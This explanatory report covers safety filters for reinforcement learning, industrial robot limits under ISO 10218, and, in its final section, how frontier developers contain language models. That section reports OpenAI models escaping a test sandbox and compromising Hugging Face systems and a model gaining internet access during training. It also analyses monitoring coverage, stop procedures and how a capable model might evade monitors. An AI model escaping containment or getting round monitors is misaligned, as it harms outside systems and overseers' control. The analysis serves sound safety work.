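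| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off abruptly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Withdrawn gradually | 27 | 5 |

There were only 27 violations during learning partly because the shield was still on for much of that time, so the 5 violations afterwards are better evidence that the agents had learned the limit. But this way of withdrawing a filter works by letting some violations happen, so a developer should use it only in a simulator or where a violation does little damage.

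### Safe regions that widen with experience

A developer can let a filter permit more as the system learns, instead of removing it. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, compare this to learning to fly a helicopter. A student pilot lifts the helicopter slightly off the ground and lands it again, hovering for longer each time. As an expert, the same pilot can fly some manoeuvres that would have been unsafe earlier.

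One method keeps the agent inside a *safe padding*, a set of allowed actions that grows with experience. The agent can see nearby dangers but doesn't know exactly where its actions will take it. It counts the outcomes of each action and uses the counts to estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. The method blocks any action whose risk reaches a fixed threshold and ranks the rest from safest to riskiest. On its first visit to a situation, the agent may take only the safest action. With more visits, it may choose from more of the list, and it estimates risk over fewer steps ahead, until it considers only the next one.

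In one test, the agent had to cross a narrow bridge in a grid where it slipped 15 per cent of the time. Without the padding, 36 per cent of training episodes ended in an unsafe state, compared with none when it was used. The padding also reduced the number of episodes the agent needed to learn from 500 to 170. In a difficult Pacman game, it cut the failure rate from 53 to 11 per cent, which would still be far too high for a physical machine.

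The ban on actions above the risk threshold stays in place however much experience the agent gains, and only the extra caution below the threshold relaxes. Hasanbeig and colleagues chose a very permissive threshold of 0.82 for the grid as an illustration, and they advise a conservative value where the environment is unknown. Shortening the forecast is also a weakness for anything slow to stop, because a one-step forecast would miss the momentum problem in the cart example.

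Visit counts should affect both a risk estimate and how far a developer trusts it. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) adds a measure of confidence for this reason. Suppose an action led to danger once in 10 attempts, or 100 times in 1,000. The estimated risk is 10 per cent in both cases. But under the inequality the paper uses, and setting aside any prior assumptions, a developer could be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 49 per cent in the first case and below about 14 per cent in the second. A rule that allowed actions only when this upper bound was below 20 per cent would permit the action after 1,000 attempts but not after 10.

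Simão, Jansen and Spaan, in *AlwaysSafe* (2021), go further by letting an agent move from a conservative policy to a greedy one during training without exceeding its safety limit. They assume that an expert can supply a small, correct model of the features that affect safety, even if nobody knows how to earn the most reward. The algorithm uses this model to compute a conservative policy that meets the limit but may ignore features that would help it earn more reward. It then computes a greedier policy and checks it against every model of the full environment that remains plausible given the data. If the policy would exceed the limit in any of them, the algorithm recomputes it with a stricter limit and checks again. If no policy passes, the agent uses the conservative one and collects more data, which narrows the range of plausible models.

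In a test where an agent walked near a cliff for 5,000 episodes, AlwaysSafe never exceeded the limit on expected cost and eventually reached the best possible performance. The limit never rose, so the agent gained freedom only through better knowledge. But the safety guarantee fails if the expert's model omits a danger.

Changing a filter also changes the conditions to which the policy has adapted. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a filter, called a shield, as its model of the environment improves. The first update, after 1,000 episodes, reduced the reward, but the policy later recovered. In most test environments, violations were about as rare as with a shield built from the true model. A developer who adjusts a filter on a frozen model should expect a similar drop without the recovery, since the policy can no longer adapt.

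### Why many designs keep the filter

Removing a safety filter makes sense only if keeping it has a drawback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a filter need not reduce performance if it prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. With enough training, an agent that trains and operates with such a filter will reach the best performance any safe policy could achieve. If the filter is kept permanently, the agent's dependence on it matters much less.

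Some designs encourage this dependence. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) also deploys the policy and filter together. Its reward contains no safety term, so the policy avoids the trade-off between safety and the task that a training penalty creates.

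A permanent filter can also catch what safety training misses. In *CarryOn* (2026), the robot policy π0.5 still committed a violation in 52.6 per cent of episodes after further training on 19,664 safe demonstrations, and a filter reduced this to 6.1 per cent. In a separate test on a physical robot, someone placed an obstacle in the way of a policy trained without obstacles. The policy completed all 20 runs without contact when it had the filter, and none of 20 when it worked alone.

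The remaining 6.1 per cent shows that real filters fall short of the ideal. The filter in *FAITH*, for example, is a neural network that only approximates the ideal filter, so the mathematical guarantee does not cover the finished system. Faults in a filter are more dangerous when the policy depends on it. Suppose a faulty sensor gives the cart's position as 0.5 m when it is really 0.9 m. The filter then permits speeds up to 5 m/s. If the policy proposes 10 m/s, the filter reduces this to 5 m/s and the cart overshoots the limit by 40 cm. If the policy has learned to propose no more than 1 m/s, the cart still stops in time. A developer who plans to keep the filter should therefore also train the policy to need it as little as possible. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this filter-aware learning.

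### Evidence that would justify removal

Much of the evidence can come from runs with the filter on. Until the filter first intervenes, a run is the same as it would have been without one. So if the filter's model is sound, the share of runs that would be safe without the filter is at least the share with no intervention. The docking results are consistent with this. Agents trained with a penalty needed about one intervention per attempt and committed about one violation without the filter, while those trained without a penalty needed 242 interventions per attempt. A delivery company could collect this evidence on real streets without exposing anyone to an unfiltered robot. It would need about 30,000 trips in a row without an intervention to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than one trip in 10,000 needs the filter.

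The developer should then switch the filter off in a simulator and test the exact checkpoint it plans to release, because dependence on the filter varies between training runs. The tests should include sensor noise, disturbances and unfamiliar layouts, and should count violations separately from completed tasks. A policy that passes in familiar conditions may still be unable to recover from an error, because the filter always prevented errors during training.

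Removing the filter should also bring a measured benefit, such as faster work or fewer false alarms, that the developer can't get by improving the filter. Carr and colleagues suggest removal where a shield is too conservative and the states it blocks are unfortunate but not critical to safety. A filter that slows the delivery robot near puddles might fit that description. A filter that stops it from entering a road on a red light should stay, because even a policy that almost never needs the filter could injure someone the one time it does.

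## Setting limits for robots that learn

Factory engineers dealt with a version of this problem long before robots could learn. When they program a robot, test it and put it into production, they decide at every stage how fast it may move and how hard it may push, based mainly on who is within its reach.

### Who is within the robot's reach

The main rules are in ISO 10218, an international standard whose new edition came out in February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, or *robot cell*. In September 2026 the European Union adopted both parts as harmonised standards. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, a manufacturer that follows them can now presume that it meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

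Suppose an engineer must stand beside a robot arm inside its cell to teach it where to pick up a part. The engineer turns a lockable switch to *manual reduced speed*. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 keeps the traditional 250 mm/s cap on reduced speed and makes the function mandatory. In this mode, a safety system must monitor the actual speed of all but the weakest robots, as two product specialists explain in KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024). When the program is ready, the engineer leaves, closes the gate and switches to *automatic*. The arm can then run at full working speed because guards keep people out. The standard also sets requirements for a manual high-speed mode, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes.

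Some cells have no fence, and people work beside the arm. Part 2 has three methods for this.

| Situation | Who can be within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual reduced speed | The person programming the arm | 250 mm/s |
| Automatic, behind guards | Nobody | Working speed, with a stop if someone enters |
| Hand-guided control | A worker leading the arm by hand | The arm moves only under the worker's control |
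| Speed and separation monitoring | A worker at a measured distance | The arm slows or stops as the worker approaches |
| Power and force limiting | A worker whom the arm may touch | Force and pressure on the body |

Slowing the arm near people greatly reduces its kinetic energy, ½mv². If the moving parts have a mass of 20 kg, the arm carries 40 joules at 2 m/s and 0.625 joules at 0.25 m/s, so eight times the speed gives 64 times the energy. Braking distance grows in the same proportion. If the arm brakes at 5 m/s², it needs 40 cm to stop from 2 m/s and about 6 mm from 0.25 m/s. A person who takes half a second to react also has less chance of moving out of the way of the faster arm, which covers a metre in that time.

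A slow robot arm can still injure someone by trapping a hand against a table and continuing to push. Part 2 therefore distinguishes contact that clamps a body part from contact that only pushes it away, and limits both force and pressure. A push of 100 newtons produces a pressure of 10 N/cm² when spread over 10 cm² of padding, but 200 N/cm² when applied through a metal edge of 0.5 cm².

A robot arm that is safe to work beside can become dangerous when fitted with a knife, so the 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* avoids the term "collaborative robot". Under the standard, only a complete application, including the tool and workpiece, can be validated as collaborative.

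Under these rules, a limit can rise or fall after programming. In a fenced cell, the permitted speed rises when the engineer leaves and production starts. If the company later moves the arm and its program to an open bench, the permitted speed or force falls, even though the program is just as mature.

ISO 10218 covers only workplaces that exclude the public, so it does not apply to a delivery robot on a pavement or a robot folding laundry in someone's home. The principle still makes sense there, but the people within reach have no training in staying clear, and some may be children.

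### Why the limit should sit outside the policy

A safety function must be far more reliable than anyone can show a learned policy to be. For the reduced-speed function, the default requirement is *performance level d*, the second-highest of five levels. According to the KEBA specialists, one way to meet the new edition's reliability requirement is to show fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 2.3 million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of components, but nobody can do that for a neural network. Showing it by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 6.8 million hours without a dangerous failure.

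The requirement is lower for machines that can do little damage. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives the limits for the new Class I as 10 kg of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and 250 mm/s. Robots in this class usually need only performance level b. Every other industrial robot is in Class II, however well its software performs.

### Simulation and the first runs on hardware

As with a safety filter, a policy should be trained under the force limit it will have later, even in a simulator, where the limit protects no one. Suppose a policy learns in simulation to insert a plug by ramming it with 200 newtons, but the controller on the real arm allows only 20. The arm will probably push weakly against the socket and get stuck.

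Some developers train a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of an action, and use it to reject actions likely to cause a collision or a spill. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that a policy may exploit errors in such a model to earn reward it would not earn in reality. It concludes that world models can't replace measurements on the robot, low-level controllers or independent safety mechanisms.

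The first hardware runs should therefore take place in an empty, guarded cell, at low speed and with a low force limit. But some tasks, such as whipping a block out of a tower or flipping an object in a pan, can't be done at 250 mm/s. A slow test would reveal little about how a policy for these tasks behaves at full speed, so the developer has to test it at full speed behind guards.

### Practice with a person ready to take over

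Real arms can now learn difficult tasks within hours. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called HIL-SERL, which works as follows:

1. A person steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that gives a reward when the task is complete.
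2. The person demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The arm practises by itself, choosing an action ten times a second. The person takes over when the arm gets stuck or heads for a situation it can't recover from.
4. The training algorithm learns from the demonstrations, the corrections and the arm's own attempts. As the policy improves, the person intervenes less and eventually stops.

The tasks included inserting computer memory, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. The timing belt took 6 hours of training, and the others took between 1 and 2.5 hours each. The final policies succeeded 100 per cent of the time on every task, compared with an average of 49.7 per cent for policies that imitated a similar amount of human data.

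The learned policies were also 1.8 times as fast on average as the imitators. An arm that follows the same path 1.8 times as fast carries about 3.2 times the kinetic energy. A robot that improves at a task can therefore cause a worse collision, which is a reason to keep its speed limit when its success rate rises.

For tasks that involve contact, Luo and colleagues limit force in a controller that runs 1,000 times a second beneath the policy. The controller acts like a spring and damper between the arm's actual position and the target the policy has chosen. A distant target would produce a large force, so the controller treats the gap as no larger than a fixed distance Δ. The resulting force is at most

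k_p × Δ + 2 × k_d × Δ × f,

where k_p is the stiffness of the spring, k_d is the strength of the damping and f is the control frequency. The first term limits a steady push. With an illustrative stiffness of 2,000 N/m and Δ of 1 cm, it is 20 newtons. The second term covers the moment when the target jumps from one side of the arm to the other. If k_d is 90 N·s/m, that term is 1,800 newtons, although the force would last only about a thousandth of a second. A developer should therefore measure peak force with a sensor as well as calculating the steady push.

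This limit lets the algorithm try random actions without breaking delicate parts, and the training procedure has no step that relaxes it. Human supervision does decrease as the policy improves, but a person couldn't replace the controller because people can't react within a few milliseconds of contact. For whipping and flipping, the policy commands forces directly, so the limit doesn't apply and keeping people out of reach becomes more important.

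Training can also expose people to a robot's movements more than production does. A person reset the timing-belt task after each attempt. The policy trained on 108,000 steps and an attempt lasted at most 200, so there were at least 540 resets. If each one meant reaching into the workspace, the person was within reach of a partly trained robot hundreds of times in six hours. The arm should be at a monitored standstill during every reset, with an interlock that keeps it there until the person is clear.

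High success rates need careful reading too. The robot completed the whole shelf in 10 out of 10 attempts, but so few attempts rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Results on one set of tasks are also a poor guide to results on another. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that HIL-SERL reached only a 10 per cent success rate on an assembly task after 140 minutes, while a newer method reached 62.5 per cent in 122 minutes.

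*Res-HIL* (2026), which trains a correction on top of an existing policy, reports even faster learning. After ten minutes of practice, its robot succeeded every time on an easy insertion task and 92 per cent of the time on a cable task. HIL-SERL never solved either of the two cable tasks in that comparison. On another task, HIL-SERL finished at 84 per cent because the test required the robot to insert the part edge-first, and in some trials it did not. Developers should define success this strictly when the way a robot does a task affects safety.

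The person who corrects the robot may also become unnecessary. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced human corrections with automatic ones and needed no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. But removing the person also removes someone who might notice a loose cable or a colleague walking up to the bench. If the person was also there for safety, the developer needs another safeguard.

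### Learning from experience in use

A robot can keep learning after it starts useful work. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, does this with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. The robot runs a frozen model and records its attempts. People label each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. The company then retrains the model on all the data for that task and puts the new version on the robot.

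Each of two rounds of folding T-shirts and shorts used 300 attempts on four robots, without human corrections. Attempts were limited to 200 seconds, so those in each round took at most about 17 robot-hours. The success rate rose above 90 per cent after the first round, and the number of items folded per hour rose by 50 per cent over the two rounds. Assembling cardboard boxes took more data, with 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. The final models ran an espresso machine for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours.

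An update can improve a robot in one respect and make it worse in another. After the first round on boxes, the robot succeeded more often but finished fewer boxes per hour. Output doubled only after the second round. A company that installed the first update without testing it might have discovered the slowdown on the production line.

Working in batches allows such tests because each new model stays frozen until the next round. Amin and colleagues chose batches for convenience and consider continuous updating a promising next step. But the pause itself is valuable for safety, and *Physical AI* recommends this kind of workflow partly because it allows independent validation between updates. Amin and colleagues retrain from the original pre-trained checkpoint in every round instead of the latest model, which they found useful for avoiding drift.

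The reward in this system is −1 for every step until the task is complete, with a large penalty for failures such as dropping a part of the espresso machine. Like the delivery robot's reward, it has no term for the safety of people nearby, so speed and force limits must be set outside the reward and hold through every round.

Even a frozen model can behave differently if someone changes its settings. The π∗0.6 model has a setting, β, that controls how strongly it favours actions associated with better results. Amin and colleagues normally leave it at 1 and warn that high values can lead to aggressive movements. An operator could raise β without changing the weights, so a safety test should cover the settings as well as the checkpoint.

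### Whether a robot keeps to its limits as it adapts

The studies of real robot arms mostly measure how well a robot learns one task. A robot that stays in use for years also has to cope with worn joints, new tools and new jobs. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots stay within their safety constraints when conditions change.

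The experiments used three environments. In the first, a robot called HalfCheetah had to run as far as possible without exceeding about 3.2 m/s. In the second, a four-legged robot called Ant had to do the same with a limit of about 2.6 m/s. After every million steps, the robot in each of these environments lost legs or got them back. In the third environment, an arm had to close a tap, push a button and shut a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug. The task changed every two million steps, and the sequence ran twice.

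Coursey and colleagues proposed two algorithms. Both build on *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), which discourages a network from changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds this penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)².

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ,old is its value at the end of an earlier task, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's choices on that task depended on that weight. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

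- *Safe EWC* also subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward, so the policy learns to avoid violations while EWC helps it remember.
- *Cost-Fisher EWC* (CF-EWC) leaves the reward alone. It divides each sample's contribution to Fᵢ by 1 plus that sample's cost, so the network can more easily change weights associated with unsafe behaviour.

The table compares them with PPO, which does not account for the constraint, and CPO, which is designed to satisfy it but has no mechanism for retaining what it learned on earlier tasks. The figures are averages over five runs and all tasks. Costs are comparable only within the same environment.

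| Algorithm | Cheetah reward | Cheetah cost | Ant reward | Ant cost | Arm success | Arm cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 7,368 | 3,282 | 9,181 | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 496 | 2,709 | 886 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 393 | 2,690 | 312 | 14% | 25,014 |
| CF-EWC | 2,067 | 6,294 | 3,740 | 11,209 | 79% | 126,259 |

Safe EWC reduced the cost by about 95 per cent on the cheetah and 97 per cent on the ant compared with PPO. On the cheetah it forgot less than CPO, with a score of 0.18 against 0.59, where 0 means no loss of performance when a task returns. Its cost advantage over CPO on the cheetah is uncertain because results varied widely between runs and tasks. With the arm, Safe EWC mostly avoided the mug by failing to do the job. Another safe algorithm, CPPO-PID, had the lowest cost and succeeded 1 per cent of the time.

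CF-EWC makes unsafe habits easier to forget, but it did not make the robots safer. This is understandable, because the robots earned more reward for running faster and nothing in the algorithm penalised speeding, so they could learn those habits again.

Changing the task was itself dangerous. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the mug and the rule about it were the same, and rose again when the button task returned. In the cheetah environment, violations increased after a change for all three algorithms whose costs Coursey and colleagues plotted, including Safe EWC.

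A further test by Coursey and colleagues shows how a constraint can be present in the code and do nothing. They moved Safe EWC's penalty from the reward to the training loss, and the cheetah's cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak. But the reward, forgetting and cost all match the results of the same algorithm with no safety penalty, down to the last reported digit. The recorded cost was probably a constant with respect to the weights, so its gradient was zero and the penalty couldn't affect training.

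These results probably understate how hard it is to adapt safely outside a simulator. The algorithms received a signal when the task changed, but a robot gets no such signal when a joint wears down. The constraints were also soft, so the algorithms could trade violations for reward. A limit that protects a person's hand can't allow that trade, and Coursey and colleagues leave hard constraints as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a robot that adapts near people needs limits that its learning algorithm can't change.

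### Commissioning a learning robot

Engineers *commission* a robot when they install it, test it and approve it for work. The following procedure adapts factory practice to a robot that learns:

1. List everyone who could be within reach during practice, resets, normal work and maintenance. Set force, speed and workspace limits for each of these situations.
2. Put the limits in mechanical stops and a safety-rated controller that the training software cannot modify. Before loading any policy, command the fastest and most forceful actions the software can send, and measure speed, stopping distance and peak force.
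3. Train in a simulator that includes the same limits.
4. Begin hardware practice in an empty, guarded cell. Stop the arm for every reset, and record safety interventions separately from corrections that only help it learn.
5. Freeze a checkpoint and its settings. Test them without human corrections, and count hard contacts and activations of the safety controller as well as completed tasks.
6. After release, collect data with the frozen checkpoint and retrain away from the robot. Repeat the tests on each new checkpoint and keep the previous one ready to restore.

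Some limits can relax as evidence accumulates, while others should stay.

| Limit | Can it relax? | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, gate interlock, mechanical stops | No | None that comes from the policy's performance |
| Force and pressure on a person | No | None that comes from the policy's performance |
| Speed in an empty, guarded cell | Yes, in steps up to the design speed | Stopping distance and contact forces measured at each step |
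| Workspace inside the guards | Yes | Tests throughout the added area, including unusual starting positions |
| Continuous human supervision | Yes | Enough work by the same checkpoint without a safety intervention |
| Random exploration | Only where nobody is within reach | Proof that the guards and controller contain the worst action |

A company can calculate how much evidence it needs to reduce supervision the same way it would for removing a safety filter. Suppose a robot completes 500 cycles a day and the company will accept at most one safety intervention per 2,500 cycles. To be 95 per cent confident that the robot meets this limit, the company needs about 7,500 consecutive cycles without an intervention, which takes 15 working days. The count applies to one checkpoint and restarts after retraining. A robot that gets new weights every night would never reach the total, so the company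 must either update it less often or keep the supervisor.

Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* explains that the company that installs a robot cell already has to supply a handbook covering its intended use, range of motion and setup. For a learning robot, the handbook should also identify the approved checkpoint and settings, and list the changes that require the robot to return to supervised practice in an empty cell. That list should include a new gripper, a repaired joint and a different product, even if the weights stay the same.

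## How frontier developers confine language models in training and in use

A language model that runs code can damage any computer it can connect to, so its developer relies on containment, the software equivalent of the fence around a factory robot. Companies that build *frontier models*, the most capable models of their time, once focused their safeguards on public release. In 2026 OpenAI moved many of its safeguards into training and testing, after incidents involving models it had not released.

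### Safeguards tied to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version of 15 April 2025) covers three abilities that could lead to severe harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets two thresholds for each ability.

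- A model with *High* capability significantly increases an existing risk. For example, it might help someone with only basic technical training to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys such a model.
- A model with *Critical* capability creates a new kind of threat. For example, it might find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until it has specified what those safeguards are, it must halt further development.

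In the biological example, the main danger of a High model comes from the people who use it, so it makes sense to add misuse safeguards before outsiders gain access. But a model can also cause harm through its own actions, without an outside user. The framework partly accounts for this. A High rating in any of the three areas requires security controls, and a High rating for cyberattacks also requires safeguards against *misalignment* (behavior the developers did not intend) before large-scale internal use. OpenAI was concerned that a model able to bypass containment or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk.

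In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned that an AI agent in internal use might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers, and that such risks could arise even during training. A test shortly before release comes too late to prevent these harms. METR compared this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories need strong security long before they have a product to sell.

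### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed, and the company paused internal access.

OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier tasks with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more misaligned actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity and restored limited access. The result is encouraging,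 but the replay used the kinds of failure that had prompted the safeguards, so it probably overstates how well they would catch a new kind.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule that applied only when a model was about to be released would therefore never have covered it, and a rule limited to training could also have missed the incident because it happened during a test.

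OpenAI announced its response on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By then it also had preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The measures were these:

- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued, as OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains.
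- It paused research jobs that let frontier models run code or use the internet, and later resumed some of them under tighter controls, as TechSpot reported.
- It began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, instead of relying mainly on tests before release.
- If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm, they had to stop the job that triggered it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

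This was less than the halt that the Preparedness Framework prescribes for a Critical model. OpenAI could reasonably reply that the evidence was preliminary. But a developer often needs further training and testing to find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that work may itself be dangerous. The rules should specify what happens until then, and the cautious choice is to treat the model as Critical unless tests show otherwise.

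On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during a training task that should have run offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also paused any work in which those models used tools. The pause lasted until 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers.

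The delay in stopping the job suggests why OpenAI later changed its procedure for doing so. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the job. If the 30-minute rule was already in force, they missed its deadline by a wide margin.

Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that by 23 October OpenAI had decided that no frontier model would have internet access during training. On 9 November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs.

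### Separate rules for research, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. In research, staff train, test and use the model inside contained environments. Internal deployment begins when employees use it for ordinary work outside those environments. The table summarises the rules as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

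| | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | No internet access; sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers | Access to the internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Use by many more people, for more tasks and in more settings |
| Monitoring | All frontier model use | All frontier model use, with special attention to data leaving the company | Most use, plus later investigations across accounts |
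| Halting | Output stops within 35 seconds of an order; a job stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access | A review tool sends risky coding actions back to the employee | Classifiers block dangerous requests and actions |
| Alignment tests | Checks during training, including how easy the model is to monitor | Tests before the model leaves containment, including replays of past coding work | More tests, automated attacks, and outside testers for the most capable models |
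| Misuse safeguards | Not among the main protections | The same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse as in the public version | Classifiers, plus vetting of users for some cyber and biology services |
| Review | Model and safeguards, before internal deployment | Model and safeguards, before external deployment | Continuing investigation of incidents |

A *classifier* here is a separate program that judges whether a request or action is dangerous. OpenAI also tests how easily it can monitor each model. A model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing anything down.

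日本時事新聞 gives three reasons for the strict research rules. Models at the research stage may not have finished safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually, and researchers sometimes use them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in fluid mathematics.

The time needed to stop a job matters, but even a fast stop can't replace containment, because agents can take many actions before it happens. If each of 10,000 agents takes one action every five seconds, they take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and 18 million in two and a half hours. The 35-second limit starts at the order to stop, so it doesn't shorten the time people spend deciding. The automatic stop for internet access removes that decision, but if detection still takes 15 minutes, the agents could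 take 1.8 million actions before the stop triggers.

Control Room resembles the safety controllers on factory robots in two ways. It cuts off the model's output in the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. And if Control Room itself fails, frontier models used in research stop producing output.

### What a safety case for training must show

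A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it in terms of whether a system is safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning.

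OpenAI adopted this wider use during the September pause. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and investigations of misalignment incidents. OpenAI treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as a long-term goal because each new level of ability can bring complex behaviour that is hard to anticipate.

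A case for one training run might have four steps:

1. The model cannot reach the live internet or other systems outside its environment. Evidence for this could come from people and other models who tried to break the containment.
2. If the model did get out, monitoring would detect it. The developer would need to know what share of the run it monitors and how often the monitor misses a staged escape.
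3. Staff or an automatic system would stop the run before serious harm occurred. Timed drills could support this claim.
4. If any of these claims proves false, the developer stops, investigates and revises the case before continuing.

OpenAI's report on the September incident, as quoted by IANS, says the safety case assumed that the model had no live internet access and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to gain it. The first assumption failed, but monitoring did detect the breach. Detection did little good while the job kept running, so a safety case also needs evidence about how long it takes to stop a job.

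The share of activity that a developer monitors has a large effect on risk. Let e be the chance that a model escapes containment during a run, c the share of activity that the developer monitors, and m the chance that the monitor misses an escape it could have seen. Then

chance of an undetected escape = e × [(1 − c) + c × m].

Suppose e is 1 in 1,000 and m is 1 in 100. With complete monitoring, an undetected escape occurs in 1 run out of 100,000. If a fifth of the activity goes unmonitored, the chance rises to about 1 in 4,800, and a better monitor would barely lower it. With no monitoring, it is 1 in 1,000.

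*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The two had access to OpenAI's internal code and monitoring configuration, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began on 21 July, 16 days after the company had started its security response to the Hugging Face incident. For those runs c was zero, so a safety case could not have claimed any protection from monitoring. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all research use of frontier models.

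The formula is also valid only if an escape doesn't make the monitor more likely to fail. A model skilled enough to defeat containment may be unusually good at avoiding detection, so developers shouldn't rely on the product of separately measured failure rates. Developers should test containment and the monitor together against the same capable attacker.

A safety case is harder to make for a model in training than for a frozen one, because a model in training may gain new abilities after its last test. The developer therefore has to rely on barriers that would hold against a considerably stronger model, or specify when the evidence stops being valid. For example, a developer might approve a training run only until the model reaches a certain score on a test of hacking skill, and then require a new safety case.

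### Whether containment should loosen as alignment improves

OpenAI's containment rules are strictest before alignment training is complete. As the company gathers evidence about the model's behaviour, it relaxes containment and relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. This order is sound because alignment training can reduce the need for containment. Suppose a partly trained model attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and containment stops 99 of every 100 attempts. Harm then reaches the outside world in one task out of a million. If alignment training reduces the rate of attempts to one in a million tasks, the developer could remove containment without increasing the rate of harm.

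It would be hard to show that training had achieved this. To be 95 per cent confident that attempts occur in no more than one task in a million, the developer would need to observe about three million tasks without an attempt, under realistic conditions. Tests missed some of the long-running model's failures before it entered internal use, and OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never match real use perfectly. The number of tasks also rises sharply after release. Monitoring therefore has to continue when containment loosens, because it can catch what the tests missed.

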